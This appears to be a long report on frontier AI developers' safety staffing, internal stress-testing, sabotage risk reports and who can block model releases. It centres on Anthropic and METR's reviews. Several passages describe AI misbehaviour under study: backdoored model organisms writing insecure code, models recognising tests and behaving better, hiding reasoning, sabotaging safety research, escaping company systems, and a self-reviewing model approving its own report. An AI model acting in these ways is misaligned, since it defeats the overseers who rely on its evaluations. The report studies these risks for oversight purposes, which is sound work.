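| Meta | Yes, version 2 (April 2026) | Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, a preparedness, red teaming and alignment team | C- |
| xAI | Yes (August 2025) | None for release decisions | Nothing public found | D |
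| Microsoft | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | Not checked | Not checked, but it has published an evaluation | Not graded |
| Nvidia | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not graded |
| Z.ai | None, by its own account | Nothing public found | A product safety team; nothing public found on safety arguments | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Model safety and security teams; nothing public found on safety arguments | D- |
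| DeepSeek | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | F |
| Mistral | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | Nothing public found | F |

Mistral's row may be the most misleading, because the company signed the European Code and so could have a framework, a risk owner and a team to support them that only its regulator knows about.

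## How many people do this work, and how can an outsider tell?

No frontier developer appears to publish a headcount for assurance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, offered the best chance of finding one, because US rules require a company selling shares to the public to report how many people it employs if that matters to investors. The rules do not require the company to report how many of those people work on safety.

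Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the total from the company's registration filing. The article gave no figure for safety or assurance staff, although the prospectus is long and could contain one.

A second report matches the total, but probably only because its average cost per employee was calculated from the same headcount. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the average employee cost Anthropic $106,920 a month in pay and shares. At that rate, a bill of $1.7 billion for three months implies 5,300 employees.

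For assurance, then, an outsider has to estimate, and the result depends heavily on who counts.

### Three rings

It helps to picture the staff in three rings, each of which includes the people in the rings inside it.

| Ring | Who is in it | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | People who write safety arguments or attack them | The lead writer and the reviewer who found the contractor tool |
| Middle | Also those who run the tests and safeguards that the arguments rest on | The red team and the engineers who run the filters |
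| Outer | Also everyone else the company calls "safety" | An analyst who bans scammers, or a researcher working on AI systems that do not exist yet |

The inner ring here includes only people whose job, for at least part of the year, is to write or challenge the safety argument. Being allowed to read an unredacted risk report does not qualify someone. If it did, Anthropic's inner ring would have at least 200 members, not counting the people who wrote the report. Security staff who protect a model from theft belong in the middle ring, because safety arguments often assume that nobody can steal the model and run it without filters. Lawyers and compliance staff are outside all three rings unless the company counts them as safety staff.

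Many of them do this part-time, so the inner ring also needs to be measured in both number of people and full-time equivalents. Two people who each spend half the year on the work count as one full-time equivalent.

### What the public sources count

Companies' own statements usually describe the outer ring. Anthropic told Axios in July 2026 that it employed "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety (Axios' *Help wanted*). Anthropic decides who counts as dedicated to safety and looks better if the number is large, so the figure is probably far too high as an estimate of either smaller ring.

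Statements also go out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI companies, compiles staff totals from company disclosures and media reports, and warns that these are not always recent. Anthropic grew by an average of 8.6 per cent a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At that rate, a six-month-old total is about two fifths too low, and dividing a current count of safety staff by it would greatly overstate their share.

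Google DeepMind's main team for severe risks is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah. In a hiring post that appears to date from 2026, Google DeepMind says the team works on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the company does. The post doesn't include the team's size or growth rate. Google DeepMind also calls stress-testing a relatively new area for the team, but the term seems to mean realistic attacks on monitoring and other controls. People who do that work belong in the middle ring, though a search for "stress testing" would wrongly put them in the inner one.

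Anthropic has also published a measure of safety effort based on computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. This share is a poor guide to staffing, because a researcher who trains experimental models can use more computing power in a day than an analyst who reviews suspicious accounts uses in a year, and someone who writes safety arguments needs very little.

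When a system card or risk report credits its contributors, the list shows who worked on that document, but it can overstate or understate the size of the core team. It may include someone who ran one test for an afternoon alongside the person who spent three months on the argument, and it may omit a colleague who looked for flaws in the draft. Outside reviewers, such as METR's, have to be excluded from the count.

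Job adverts measure planned hiring. In July 2026, Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. The roles included analysts for nuclear weapons, chemicals and explosives, cybercrime and financial scams. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a copy saved on 11 November 2026. Those figures cover safety, policy and security together. The board selects which jobs to list, which probably explains why its total for Anthropic is only slightly higher than Axios's despite covering many more kinds of work.

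The number of adverts can also differ from the number of jobs. Google DeepMind's hiring post sends American and British applicants to separate adverts, each for several roles, so counting adverts could include the same job twice or miss several others. A company may withdraw an advert without hiring anyone, and a team that keeps losing people can advertise as much as one that is growing.

Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, show who claims to work at a company and under what title. Some people have no profile or don't update it after leaving. The larger problem is that AI companies use vague titles. Google DeepMind considers the posts on Shah's team "member of technical staff" roles, a title that could equally describe someone who trains models. Searching job titles for "safety case" would therefore miss most of the people who write safety cases.

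Current and former staff can describe work that their employer does not. OpenAI's safety cases programme had co-leaders, according to the dismissed researchers' letter, so the company's inner ring must have had at least two members at some point since 2025. Staff are most reliable about small teams they know well. For example, Platformer's count of seven people on OpenAI's mission alignment team is unlikely to be far wrong.

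Broader estimates from insiders are harder to use. The former researcher who estimated that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its artificial general intelligence safety staff by August 2024 was using his own category. It is closest to the outer ring and included many people who did research on future models. The departures were a loss of expertise, but they are weak evidence of how many people were checking the safety of the models OpenAI was about to release, and they happened too long ago to show how many do so now.

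An outside survey can put the same question to every company, but four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey did not reply. Z.ai reported at least ten technical staff, but that figure is a minimum and covers product safety, so it does not show how many people work on internal assurance and safety cases.

Outsiders working inside a company could get a better count. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that he wants them to have access like an employee's. Anthropic plans to let them see much the same internal data as its own risk assessment teams. An embedded evaluator could probably count the inner ring in a day, but the three measurements Anthropic has proposed to publish don't include staff numbers.

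### Estimating a team from two lists of names

If a company credits contributors in two documents, an outsider can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many people appear on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Larkfield's first risk report lists n₁ people, its second lists n₂, and m people are on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all N contributors, the share of it that was also on the first list, m / n₂, should be about the same as the share of all contributors who were on the first list, n₁ / N. Rearranging gives

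N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 40 names on the first list, 45 on the second and 30 on both, the estimated total, N, is 40 × 45 / 30, or 60. The two lists contain 55 different people between them, so about five contributors are missing from both.

The second list is rarely a fair sample, because the same people tend to work on every report. Suppose Larkfield has 100 contributors. Thirty work on every report, and each of the other seventy has a 20% chance of working on any given one. Each list will have about 30 + 14 = 44 names. The overlap will be the thirty regulars plus about three of the others, since 70 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.8. The formula gives 44 × 44 / 32.8, or 59, which is 41 too few. The regulars increase the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

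More generally, if person i has a chance pᵢ of appearing on each list, the formula gives roughly

N ≈ (Σ pᵢ)² / Σ pᵢ²

This equals the true number only when everybody has the same chance, and otherwise it is lower.

Staff turnover has the opposite effect. If a fifth of the people on the first list leave before the second report, the overlap shrinks by about a fifth and the estimate rises by a quarter. Rapid hiring also makes the lists less alike. These errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

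### A worked estimate for Anthropic

The number of people doing this work is easiest to estimate at Anthropic, because the company's total staff is known for a recent date. The following estimate is for 30 September 2026, before the company announced its largest transfer of engineers to safety work. It is based on job adverts and company statements, and doesn't require lists of names.

The estimate for the outer ring is based on the word "hundreds", which literally means at least 200. A company with 1,000 safety staff would probably have said "a thousand", so 900 is a reasonable upper figure. The middle figure of 400 is about double the lower figure and a little under half the upper one. The estimate assumes that what Anthropic told Axios in July was still true in September. If staff were divided in the same way as computing power, 6 per cent of 5,300 would be 318. That is within the range,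 but the agreement means little for the reasons above.

For the middle ring, vacancies can serve as a rough measure of staff. A team of S people that grows at a monthly rate g hires gS people a month. If each post stays open for T months, the team will have about g × S × T adverts open at any time. With V adverts, the size of the team is therefore

S = V / (g × T)

Axios counted 32 adverts. Google DeepMind says its hiring usually takes at least a couple of months, so three months is a plausible guess for Anthropic. If the misuse teams grew at the company's average rate of 8.6% a month, they had 32 / (0.086 × 3), or about 124 people. If posts stayed open for four months, the estimate falls to 93. If they stayed open for three months but the teams grew half as fast as the company, it rises to 248.

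The result could be too high because some adverts are never filled or only replace people who left, and because it includes analysts who work only on financial scams, even though they belong in the outer ring. Adverts that lead to several hires could make it too low.

The middle ring also contains people who test for dangerous abilities, check whether models behave as intended, monitor AI agents and guard the models from theft. There is no good public basis for estimating their number, so the estimate assumes half as many as misuse staff in the low case, the same number in the middle case, and one and a half times as many in the high case. That gives totals of about 140, 250 and 620. These include the inner ring, since most people who contribute to risk reports spend the rest of the year on tests or safeguards.

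The inner ring's small full-time core consists of the Responsible Scaling Policy team, the people who coordinate the reports, and the Alignment Stress-Testing team. The inner ring also includes the researchers who contribute to each report, of whom there are "dozens" according to Anthropic's August 2026 advert. Some of them may only supply results, in which case counting them all would make the estimate too high.

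| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time writers, reviewers and coordinators | 5 | 10 | 20 | Guess, from the posts and teams Anthropic has described |
| Other contributors to risk reports | 24 | 40 | 80 | "Dozens" |
| Weeks each contributor spends on them, out of 48 a year | 2 | 6 | 12 | Guess, for two reports in 2026 |
| Months a misuse post stays open | 4 | 3 | 3 | Google DeepMind's experience |
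| Monthly growth of the misuse teams | 8.6% | 8.6% | 4.3% | Company average, halved in the high case |
| Other middle-ring staff for each misuse worker | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Guess |
| Outer ring | 200 | 400 | 900 | "Hundreds" |

In the middle case, forty contributors each spend six weeks a year on the reports, which is equivalent to five full-time people (40 × 6 / 48). Adding the core of ten gives fifteen. The same calculation gives six in the low case and forty in the high case.

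| Ring | Low | Middle | High | Share of 5,300 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner, in people | 29 | 50 | 100 | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| Inner, in full-time equivalents | 6 | 15 | 40 | 0.1% to 0.8% |
| Middle | 140 | 250 | 620 | 2.6% to 11.7% |
| Outer | 200 | 400 | 900 | 3.8% to 17.0% |

Someone who asks how many people at Anthropic work on safety could thus hear "15" or "400", and both answers could be right. The low and high columns each combine assumptions that all push the estimate in the same direction, so the extremes are unlikely. But they are not statistical limits, and the true number could fall outside them if "dozens" or "hundreds" has been misinterpreted.

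The inner ring is small at every estimate in the range. Even in the high case, fewer than one employee in fifty writes or attacks safety arguments, and the work takes up less than 1 per cent of the company's labour. For the inner ring to reach 5 per cent of staff, "dozens" of contributors would have to mean about 250. It is also safe to conclude that the outer ring is much bigger, because its lowest figure, 200, is twice the highest count of people in the inner ring and five times the highest figure in full-time equivalents.

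A small core team may be enough, because a safety argument needs a few people who understand all of it, and a hundred authors might well produce a worse one. But fifteen full-time equivalents would have to cover every model and every type of danger in two company-wide reports a year, and also write the separate assessments of individual models. Losing a few people at once would noticeably reduce the team's capacity.

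The figures aren't enough to tell whether safety's share of the staff has grown. Anthropic's workforce was 5.6 times as large in September 2026 as at the end of 2024, so an outer ring of 400 would have kept its share only if it had started at about 71. If it had started at 150, the company could truthfully say that it had more than doubled its safety staff, even though their share of all staff had fallen from 16 per cent to under 8 per cent.

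Vacancy counts also can't show which company has the larger team, because a small group growing quickly can advertise as many posts as a large group growing slowly. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had 28 openings on the 80,000 Hours job board. If each post stayed open for three months, 28 openings would fit a group of about 109 people growing at Anthropic's rate of 8.6 per cent a month, or a group of about 467 growing at 2 per cent.

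### The engineers Anthropic moved

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the largest addition to a developer's safety staff for which this report's public sources give a date.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the first group came from the teams for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning (later training by reward) and inference (running the finished model for users).

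Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time. The company had been publicly traded for less than a month. Since shareholders can sue over false statements, the number of transfers is probably accurate, though "more than 100" is only a minimum.

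The transfer affects each ring differently. Another 100 people would enlarge the outer ring by half in the low case, by a quarter in the middle case and by about a ninth in the high case. Most would also join the middle ring, because safety arguments rest on safeguards and monitoring. None of the four destinations is a team that writes or challenges those arguments, so the inner ring may not have grown. The people in it may even have more work, because someone has to explain how far each new safeguard reduces the risk.

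Press accounts can make this unclear. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) described the same move as reassigning more than 100 engineers to Anthropic's "safety team". A reader who assumed that all these engineers judge whether a model is safe would get a count at least twice the high estimate for the inner ring.

The engineers' skills matter as well as their number. Someone who has trained large models knows where a monitoring system is likely to fail and can start fixing it quickly. Judging whether a body of evidence supports a claim about risk is a different skill, and few people at any of these companies have practiced it much.

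The move also shows that counting vacancies can miss internal transfers. Anthropic had no need to advertise for engineers it already employed, so an outsider could not have seen the transfer on its job board. Nor would the job board show it if the engineers later went back to building models.

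## Does internal stress-testing change the safety argument?

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team appears to be the only group at the company whose main purpose is to find fault with its safety reasoning. Evan Hubinger started it in January 2024 with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid. Anthropic gave them a mandate to look for ways its plans for keeping models safe could fail, and to demonstrate those failures by experiment. Hubinger described the job as trying to prove that the plans wouldn't work and that the company had to change course, if that was true.

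Hubinger's team examines whether the company's tests for dangerous abilities, and its promises about what to do with the results, would be enough to deal with the danger. The team doesn't run those tests or red-team the models. If a model passes every test for deception, for example, a stress-tester asks whether a deceptive model would have passed too.

Stress-testing became part of Anthropic's formal procedure in October 2024, when a new version of the RSP required internal feedback on each Capability Report and Safeguards Report. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) wrote that his team was responsible for this review. He called it a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the tests and build the safeguards, and the three lines model would also place it there.

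The team also builds "model organisms" for research. These are models with a deliberate fault, much as medical researchers breed mice with a disease to study it. In one study, the models had a hidden tendency to write insecure code under certain conditions, and ordinary safety training did not remove it. Hubinger sees two uses for such models. They can test a safety case, because an argument is bad if it would also apply to a model with a known fault. And if nobody can write a convincing safety case for some future system, they can serve as evidence to decision makers that a pause might be worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

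### The pilot report of 2025

The best-documented test of this arrangement is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4, published on 28 October 2025 with separate reviews by the stress-testing team and METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented it as practice for arguments that the RSP might later require. They concluded that the risk of sabotage, meaning the model acting on its own in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, was "very low, but not completely negligible". They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it described the level of risk without arguing that the risk was below a limit set in advance.

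The RSP then in force would have let Anthropic keep selling Opus 4, which had been on the market since May, even if both reviewers had rejected the report. Anthropic had determined that the model was below the automated research threshold that would have made such an argument compulsory, and Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under the policy. The low stakes probably made it easier for everyone to be candid, but they also make the pilot weak evidence of how reviewers and authors behave when an objection would block a launch.

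*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that the safety case team had originally planned three separate arguments: that the model couldn't commit serious sabotage, that it wouldn't, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do some frightening things. The team was fairly sure that Opus 4 had no lasting hidden aims, but could not rule out rare lapses. No frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed to argue convincingly that it would catch a model attempting sabotage.

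They instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research, escaping from the company's computers or distorting decisions inside a government. Three general claims supported the analysis:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
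- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

For each pathway, the authors judged how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent inclinations, Anthropic's chances of noticing, and factors specific to that pathway. They were least able to rule out leaks of company secrets, but considered these the furthest removed from a catastrophe. They gave no overall probability because they could not agree on one.

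Anthropic also listed conditions that would cast doubt on the report, including a sudden jump in ability from one model to the next and large-scale use of Claude by another major AI developer. When it was published, the report already left out two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, neither of which met these conditions.

Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review. Their team had the unredacted text and evidence left out of the report. It had previously assessed the evidence that Opus 4 was below the autonomy threshold, so it knew the model well. According to Bowman, the team checked the report's facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

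METR reached much the same verdict by a different route. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a process that began on 20 August and ended with the draft of 26 October, 67 days later. The internal team had its own draft review ready soon after METR began, so it must have started earlier. METR agreed that the risk was low, but had three objections that it rated significant:

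- The claim about hidden reasoning concerned complex tasks, and Anthropic had leaned on it in places where the reasoning might be simple.
- Anthropic had been too confident that the model behaved normally in tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and METR did not think the company had excluded this.
- For two pathways, Anthropic had not explained how it decided that sabotage would be too complex for the model.

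METR's smaller objections were about the strength of the evidence. For example, Anthropic had counted the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they were wrong.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Some issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more issues than the difference between the totals. It did so partly by editing the report and partly by giving METR more information. The redactions were small, and METR found them justified. Bowman and colleagues did not agree with every remaining concern in the two reviews. They thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but they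 preferred to publish what they had.

### A wrong answer about training

METR's most useful contribution began when it asked Anthropic, in a questionnaire, to confirm several assumptions behind the report, including that training had not discouraged the model from writing out harmful reasoning. If training has penalised a model for revealing bad intentions, their absence from its written reasoning is much less reassuring.

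Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication, which became clear only because of METR's questions.

Anthropic already had the relevant facts, and its stress-testing team had as much right to ask for them as METR did, but the team's early draft review evidently did not uncover them. An outsider who does not know what everyone at the company believes about its training may be more likely to ask for proof.

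The discovery led Anthropic to move away from this kind of pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues credited the drafting and both reviews with supporting changes to how the company trains models. The improvement may not have lasted, since thezvi lists, among the process failures in the August 2026 risk report, a case in which Anthropic exposed models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

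### From pilot to routine

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated the risk "very low but not negligible", the same as in the pilot. As in the pilot, the stress-testing team received the redacted passages and METR saw a draft of the team's review. METR worked much faster this time. It received the report on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic its comments after 14 days. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

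METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) exists in two versions, one for each draft of Anthropic's report, so the effect of the comments is unusually easy to see. METR recommended reading the earlier version because it assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

The edits removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For instance, Anthropic argued in the first draft that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but it had looked mainly at reinforcement learning. METR pointed out that such goals could also come from other stages of training. After the revision, METR dropped the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on that claim. It remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment. Six significant issues were left, twice as many as at the end of the pilot.

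METR still agreed with the overall rating, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer working before Anthropic released the model would not have had it.

One of METR's minor objections was to how Anthropic described a staff survey. To show that Opus 4.6 could not do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff believed it could be made to do so within three months. The system card had disclosed that three of the 16 first thought this likely and two thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR considered Anthropic's wording somewhat overstated and thought the follow-up might have pressured the five. The objection remained in the March version.

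In another exchange, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of covert misbehaviour than the published result implied. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

Two changes since the 2025 pilot report made the argument easier to defend. Anthropic cut the list of pathways from nine to eight by dropping leaks of company secrets, the pathway the pilot report had been least able to rule out. The pilot report considered leaks far removed from catastrophe, which would be a fair reason to drop them. Anthropic also removed a condition under which other AI developers' use of Claude at scale might have voided the 2025 report. In both versions of its review, METR asked Anthropic to restore the condition, but Anthropic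 did not. In the 2026 report, Anthropic expected substantial use of Opus 4.6 by major technology companies, in some cases including other frontier developers.

METR's verdict on the automated research section of the February 2026 company-wide report was the harshest in the series. Staff survey evidence was again a weak point, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

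By August the rating for automated research had risen from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the new report, describes the rating as staying at "low", which suggests that Anthropic had already raised it since February. METR's criticism may have contributed. But the models had also improved, and Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering further gains, so the company had reason to be less sure even without that criticism.

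The August report rated misalignment higher because Anthropic was uncertain, not because it had new evidence, according to The Next Web. The conclusion did change, but Anthropic did not attribute the change to a reviewer, and METR's written reviews came out only afterwards.

| Document | Known reviewers | Time | Redactions | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Opus 4 (October 2025) | Stress-testing team, METR | 67 days for METR | Small; METR found them justified | Evidence, wording and training practice; same rating |
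| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (February 2026) | Stress-testing team, METR | 14 days to METR's first comments | Five passages; METR suggested publishing part of one | Arguments for some claims; same rating |
| February 2026 report, automated research | METR | Review published in May | METR's review mentions none in particular | Anthropic expected to revise the section; rating "low" by August |
| August 2026 report, misalignment | Claude, METR | 24 minutes for Claude | METR worked from the internal version | Rating up to "low" before METR published |
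| August 2026 report, automated research | METR | Review published 12 weeks after the report | METR had much fuller access to internal data | METR agreed that the risk was low |

Access inside the company has narrowed too. All technical employees could see the full text of the pilot, but since July 2026 Anthropic has guaranteed an unredacted risk report to only about 200 staff, so fewer people outside the formal review can spot a mistake in a sensitive passage.

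### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model produced a review in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The review opens by disclosing the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess a report about Claude models.

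Bowman spent most of his months on the pilot gathering information from hundreds of people about who would notice strange behaviour and what they would do next. A model that can search the company's records might find in minutes that two teams describe the same safeguard differently, while a person would need weeks to read that much material. Staff can check such a finding themselves, so it is useful even if they don't trust the model.

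A favourable verdict is much weaker evidence. If Mythos 5 had dangerous aims and could hide them, it would have good reason to approve the report, just as a trustworthy model would approve a sound one. The approval therefore does little to help Anthropic distinguish the two cases, which is the section's purpose. Using another developer's model would reduce this problem but would give a competitor's system access to Anthropic's secrets.

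METR had raised a related concern in March about Anthropic's use of a single AI model to scan its training tasks for bad incentives. It recommended using several different models for important reviews and having people check the models' judgements.

### What would count as success?

A stress-testing team that never changes a rating could be doing excellent work, because the ratings might be right, or it could be not looking hard enough. The value of its approval depends on how often it would catch a serious error if there were one.

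Suppose that one in twenty of Larkfield's safety arguments contains a serious error, and that its reviewer catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. After the reviewer approves an argument, the chance that it contains a serious error is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) = 0.026

or about 2.6 per cent, down from 5. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would bring it down to 0.5 per cent, and one who catches one in ten only to 4.5. All three would have written "we agree with the conclusion".

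Anthropic does not appear to have published a catch rate for its internal reviewers. It could measure one by planting errors in a draft and counting how many the reviewers find. Researchers have already run a similar test by giving a model a hidden fault and asking auditors to find it, and Anthropic used the auditors' success as evidence in the pilot. METR was not very convinced, because the faults were broad and easy to trigger, while the worrying ones are rare or subtle. Planting errors in a safety argument would have the same weakness, but an easy test would still be better than none.

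Without a catch rate, one has to judge the reviews by what changed. Reviewers clearly improved the arguments. In both rounds where METR compared drafts, Anthropic fixed claims that were vague or poorly supported. There is also decent evidence that review changed Anthropic's practice, since METR's questions about training led to corrections and contributed to a different approach in later models. But the effect of the reviews is hard to separate from the effect of writing the argument down. Bowman recalled that the people drafting the pilot found, without a reviewer's prompting, a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine pathways.

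No rating is publicly known to have changed because of the stress-testing team. It is also unclear how much the team contributed to the other improvements, because Bowman and colleagues credited the two reviews jointly. The best-documented correction came from METR.

Some objections recurred. In October 2025 METR raised the problem of models recognising tests, and the problem came up again in March 2026 as part of METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. The pilot report had already put wider automatic monitoring of internal use at the top of its list of possible improvements. Four months later METR was recommending that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its staff's coding sessions with Claude, up from 10 per cent. These problems are expensive to solve, and four months is not long. Still, if the same objection survives several rounds of review while the rating stays the same, the reviewers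 are mainly documenting the weakness.

The clearest problem that reviewers missed is the gap in filtering contractor chats, which was still open when Anthropic published its February risk report. The pilot's reviewers had no reason to look for it, because they were reviewing sabotage by the model, not misuse by people. Whoever checked the February account of the company's biological safeguards did have a reason, and like the reviewer at Larkfield, they needed a complete list of the ways to access the model. Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of biological risk once it knew about the gap.

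### Insiders and outsiders

The stress-testing team can see things that an outside reviewer may not know to ask about. Its members work with the models every day, know which experiments went badly, and can talk directly to the engineer who built a filter. As an outside reviewer, METR had to negotiate for access, and it took several attempts to work out what to request and how Anthropic should share it. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models. It also planned to interview employees to check the answers to its questionnaire, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's, which offers a little reassurance.

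Insiders also work for the same company as the authors and receive part of their pay in Anthropic shares. This can matter even if nobody pressures them. They have heard the same explanations at the same meetings, and may treat as settled something that an outsider would question. The episode with the training question fits this pattern. The staff survey may fit it too, though the five employees could have misread the original question and corrected themselves. The stress-testing team also specialises in model organisms, so when a report relies on them as evidence, the team may be judging a method it helped to develop.

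A second review helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. At Larkfield, adding a second reviewer who also catches half of all serious errors would cut the chance that one remains from 2.6 to 1.3 per cent, provided that the errors each reviewer misses are unrelated. If the second reviewer misses exactly what the first missed, the chance stays at 2.6 per cent. METR read a draft of the internal review in both 2025 and 2026, which saved time and probably improved METR's questions, but also meant that the two verdicts were not fully independent.

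METR's independence also has limits. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR's only change was to reword one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. METR wants future agreements to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. It has no financial relationship with Anthropic, but it depends on the company's invitation to do further reviews.

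Anthropic's internal and outside reviews are difficult to compare with those at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had published a complete argument about misalignment for an internal team to criticise. METR had used a similar questionnaire in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, so at least one of the outside checks is not unique to Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews written reports on capabilities and safeguards, so it could do the same job as Hubinger's team. To judge whether it does, an outsider would need to see the group's objections and the drafts from before and after them, as Anthropic and METR have released for Anthropic's reviews.

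## Who can stop or delay a release?

Anthropic's stress-testers can tell the chief executive that a safety argument is wrong, but they cannot hold back the model. The people who decide will hear their objection first, but can still go ahead with the release unless someone with a veto refuses. At Larkfield, the reviewer who found the contractor tool had no veto either, and the objection changed the release because the people who did have one took it seriously.

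### The written rules

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and about the plans based on it. Both must approve a risk report, so presumably either can refuse. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and it leaves open who appoints the RSO and who can remove them. The post has not always been separate from research, since in October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer.

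The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision after the two executives have made it, with one exception. If a comparison with competitors' models, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must each approve the report. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is "major". If the chief executive and the RSO do, they decide whether the board and the Trust must approve the report.

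These steps apply to risk reports, but new models often come out between reports. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not require the same internal criticism or board notice for that analysis. The authority for such a release seems to come from one line in the RSO's list of duties, which covers approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions.

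At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework that leadership can act without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, so a majority of its members might not control its advice.

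OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and the framework allows the board to reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, describes safety decisions as the one narrow area where the non-profit kept full control. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but would not say whether it had ever stopped a release.

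OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives a second board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland, oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. It doesn't explicitly give them the power to block a model.

Google DeepMind's rules are harder to determine. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, allowed general release of a model at a critical level only after a corporate governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council, had found the safety case adequate. Version 3.1 does not name a governance body. Google does not appear to have published who sits on the Launch Review forum that approves releases, whether one member can block a launch or who can overrule it. The governance lead's role in launches could include a vote or be limited to giving an opinion.

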